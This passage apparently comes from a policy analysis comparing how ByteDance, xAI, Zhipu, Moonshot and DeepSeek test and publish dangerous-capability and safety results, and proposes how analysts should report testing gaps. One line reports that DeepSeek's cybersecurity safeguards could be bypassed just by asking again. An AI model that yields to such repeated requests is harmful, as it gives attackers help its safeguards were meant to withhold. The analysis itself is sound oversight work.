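ByteDance is the most useful case in China because it has weak ties and keeps its flagship models on its own servers. It therefore can't justify limited testing by saying that users could remove the safeguards or that outsiders will test the weights. Closed release also gives it practical reasons to test its filters, monitoring and refusals. Yet SemiAnalysis matched results to only 2 of its 120 releases, and the finding that no major Chinese developer had published full dangerous-capability results includes ByteDance.

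If open release were the main reason for thin testing records, ByteDance's record should be much better than DeepSeek's or Zhipu's. Its published record is apparently no better, which suggests that something the three companies share, such as weak ties or being based in China, matters more. But ByteDance is only one company, and it may have tested privately.

xAI is closed and American, and its ties are moderate. It launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published a model card about six weeks later. The card covered hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry, hacking puzzles, refusals and dishonesty. xAI's card for Grok 4.1, in November 2025, came out with the model.

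That is much more than ByteDance published, and less than OpenAI and Anthropic published in their long reports. The order matches the strength of the three groups' ties. xAI used WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge that the Center for AI Safety helped develop, and the centre's head had advised the company. Ties might work through such advice, since an adviser who builds tests can easily introduce them to a developer, but WMDP is public and Meta uses it too.

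xAI's delay in publishing its Grok 4 results shows that a closed developer with some ties can still report too late for outsiders to judge a release. Country could also explain the gap between xAI and ByteDance. American customers, journalists and competitors expected a safety report from xAI, and researchers at other AI companies publicly criticised it for launching Grok 4 without one. ByteDance faced less of this pressure.

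xAI has published weights as well, but only for older models. In August 2025, the same week as the Grok 4 card, it released the weights of Grok 2.5, apparently without a comparable card. The release explanation predicts this, but so does a rule of testing only the most capable models.

### Open developers compared with one another

Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek all publish the weights of their main models and work under the same government, so neither release strategy nor country can explain differences between them.

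Zhipu's record improved in the summer of 2026. CAISI found no results from Zhipu on the hacking ability, agent security or safeguards of GLM-5.2, which came out in June. For GLM-5.3, Zhipu gave selected security partners early access and published the weights only after completing safety evaluations. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) links the staged release with what it calls a billion-dollar bet on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

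Funding interpretability research is weaker evidence than the staged release, because a company can study its models' internal workings for many reasons without testing whether they help with weapons. By SemiAnalysis's mid-September cut-off, Zhipu had not published results covering all three severe risks.

Moonshot seemed to have at least as much reason to test. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, drew so much attention that Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* called it the AI industry's second "DeepSeek moment", after the worldwide reaction to R1. But Moonshot had not published results covering all three severe risks by mid-September either. With Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it reported a hacking score and the effect of removing cyberattack material from training. This is a dangerous-capability result, and more specific than anything Zhipu is known to have published about hacking,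 but it covers only one domain.

DeepSeek has the most detailed written commitments of the three, and it paid for an outside assessment that covered all its main risk domains, but the assessment came out more than three months after the weights. The ranking therefore depends on what an analyst values. DeepSeek comes first for breadth, Zhipu for acting before release, and Moonshot for publishing a number about a safeguard that downloaders can't simply switch off.

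Contact with safety groups may account for some of the differences. Zhipu wrote its risk framework with Concordia AI, and DeepSeek hired Concordia. Moonshot has no equally visible link, and its published testing is the narrowest. But a company that has already decided to take severe risks seriously will naturally look for expert help, so the contact could be a result of that decision rather than its cause.

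### DeepSeek over time

Following one developer over time keeps its country and founder the same, and in DeepSeek's case its release model as well. DeepSeek published weights throughout 2025 and 2026. In its December 2026 policy it said it would keep releasing open-weight models, and ChinaTechNews reports that it mainly uses the permissive MIT licence for them.

DeepSeek's testing record changed a great deal. It reported no safety evaluation for V3. It published R1's weights in January 2025 but did not report tests of harmful answers and jailbreaks until September, in the supplementary material to the R1 paper in *Nature*. In December 2025 it released V3.2, which it said came close to the best American models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the system card, but acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing them.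 Within a year DeepSeek had paid for Concordia's assessment and adopted a policy that requires tests in four risk domains before it publishes any weights.

This history rules out the strongest form of the release explanation, that publishing weights is enough to stop a developer from taking on serious testing. Open release also can't by itself explain why DeepSeek's behaviour changed, because DeepSeek published its weights both before and after the change. The evidence is limited, though, because DeepSeek has so far only made commitments, and it won't be clear whether it has carried them out until it publishes its next model cards. Open release could also have discouraged testing while DeepSeek's models were weak and stopped doing so once they became more capable.

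Several other things changed in the same period.

DeepSeek may have adopted its policy because its models had become better at hacking and biology, which made an untested release riskier. Their position relative to rivals is a less likely reason. Concordia put the August version of V4 Pro below the strongest open-weight models in every domain, so that model would probably fall into the lowest tier of DeepSeek's policy. But DeepSeek may have had a stronger, unreleased model in mind.

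**Contact with safety groups.** DeepSeek's policy uses red-line categories from a framework that Concordia co-wrote, so at least some of the content came from safety researchers. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that DeepSeek gave Fangcun AI no money, free computing or private access for its October tests. Those tests therefore don't count as a tie between the two, though they may have put pressure on DeepSeek.

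**Political pressure.** Foreign governments began objecting to DeepSeek in early 2025. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* lists Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea among those that blocked the app or banned it from government devices. They were concerned about how it handled data, and DeepSeek still released V3.2 about ten months later with no mention of safety tests. Pressure over dangerous capabilities and openness came in 2026. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* that Beijing was considering controls on model weights. The same month, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities had begun building a safety benchmark. According to AI Under Heaven, the UK's AI Security Institute found that people could get past DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards just by asking again.

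The threat of controls on open release could lead open-weight developers to test more, because a company that wants to keep publishing weights has to persuade officials that it can recognise a model too dangerous to publish. A closed developer has less need to persuade them.

ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) lists a 50 billion yuan funding round for DeepSeek, of which 30 billion came from large institutional investors, including the Chinese government. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that by October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion more, with the technology company Tencent among the backers. Outside money makes testing easier to afford, and investors with this much at stake may have asked how DeepSeek would avoid a disaster or a government ban.

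Analysts can't separate these causes using DeepSeek's history, but Moonshot's may help. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot publishes weights, makes highly capable models and faces the same officials. If capability and political pressure were enough to produce DeepSeek's policy, Moonshot should adopt a similar one soon. If it doesn't, contact with Concordia is more likely to be part of the explanation. If Moonshot hires a safety group and then writes a policy, that order would also be informative, but analysts would still need to find out why it hired the group.

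### How to report a result

Anyone who compares developers' testing should publish three figures and the number of developers each is based on. Case B of the worked example can illustrate the figures.

1. **The raw gap.** This is the difference before any adjustment, 50 points in Case B. It includes everything that differs between the two groups.
2. **The gap within each release type.** In Case B, it is 20 points for both closed and open releases. The analyst should report the two gaps separately, since an average would hide a pattern like Case C's. If a group contains no developers, the analyst should leave that gap blank and not let a regression fill it.
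3. **The strength of an unmeasured factor that would remove the remaining gap.** Such a factor has to be more common among strong-tie developers, and it has to raise testing.

A simple formula gives the third figure if the factor raises testing by the same amount in both groups:

gap explained = difference in how common the factor is × effect of the factor on testing

The table shows some combinations that would explain Case B's remaining 20 points entirely.

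| How much more common the factor is among strong-tie developers | How much it would have to raise the testing rate |
|---|---|
| 25 points | 80 points |
| 50 points | 40 points |
| 80 points | 25 points |

These combinations mean little until the analyst compares them with real factors, and country is the most obvious one to try. All three strong-tie developers in the comparison are mainly American, counting Google, while only three of the other twelve are (xAI, Meta and Amazon). Being American is therefore 75 percentage points more common among the strong-tie developers, and it would have to raise the testing rate by about 27 points to remove a 20-point gap.

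An effect of that size is quite possible, especially on published testing. Large American developers face California's disclosure law and journalists who notice missing safety reports, while Chinese developers may report mainly to officials. Comparing only American companies would avoid the problem, but xAI, Meta and Amazon would then have to represent every developer without strong ties.
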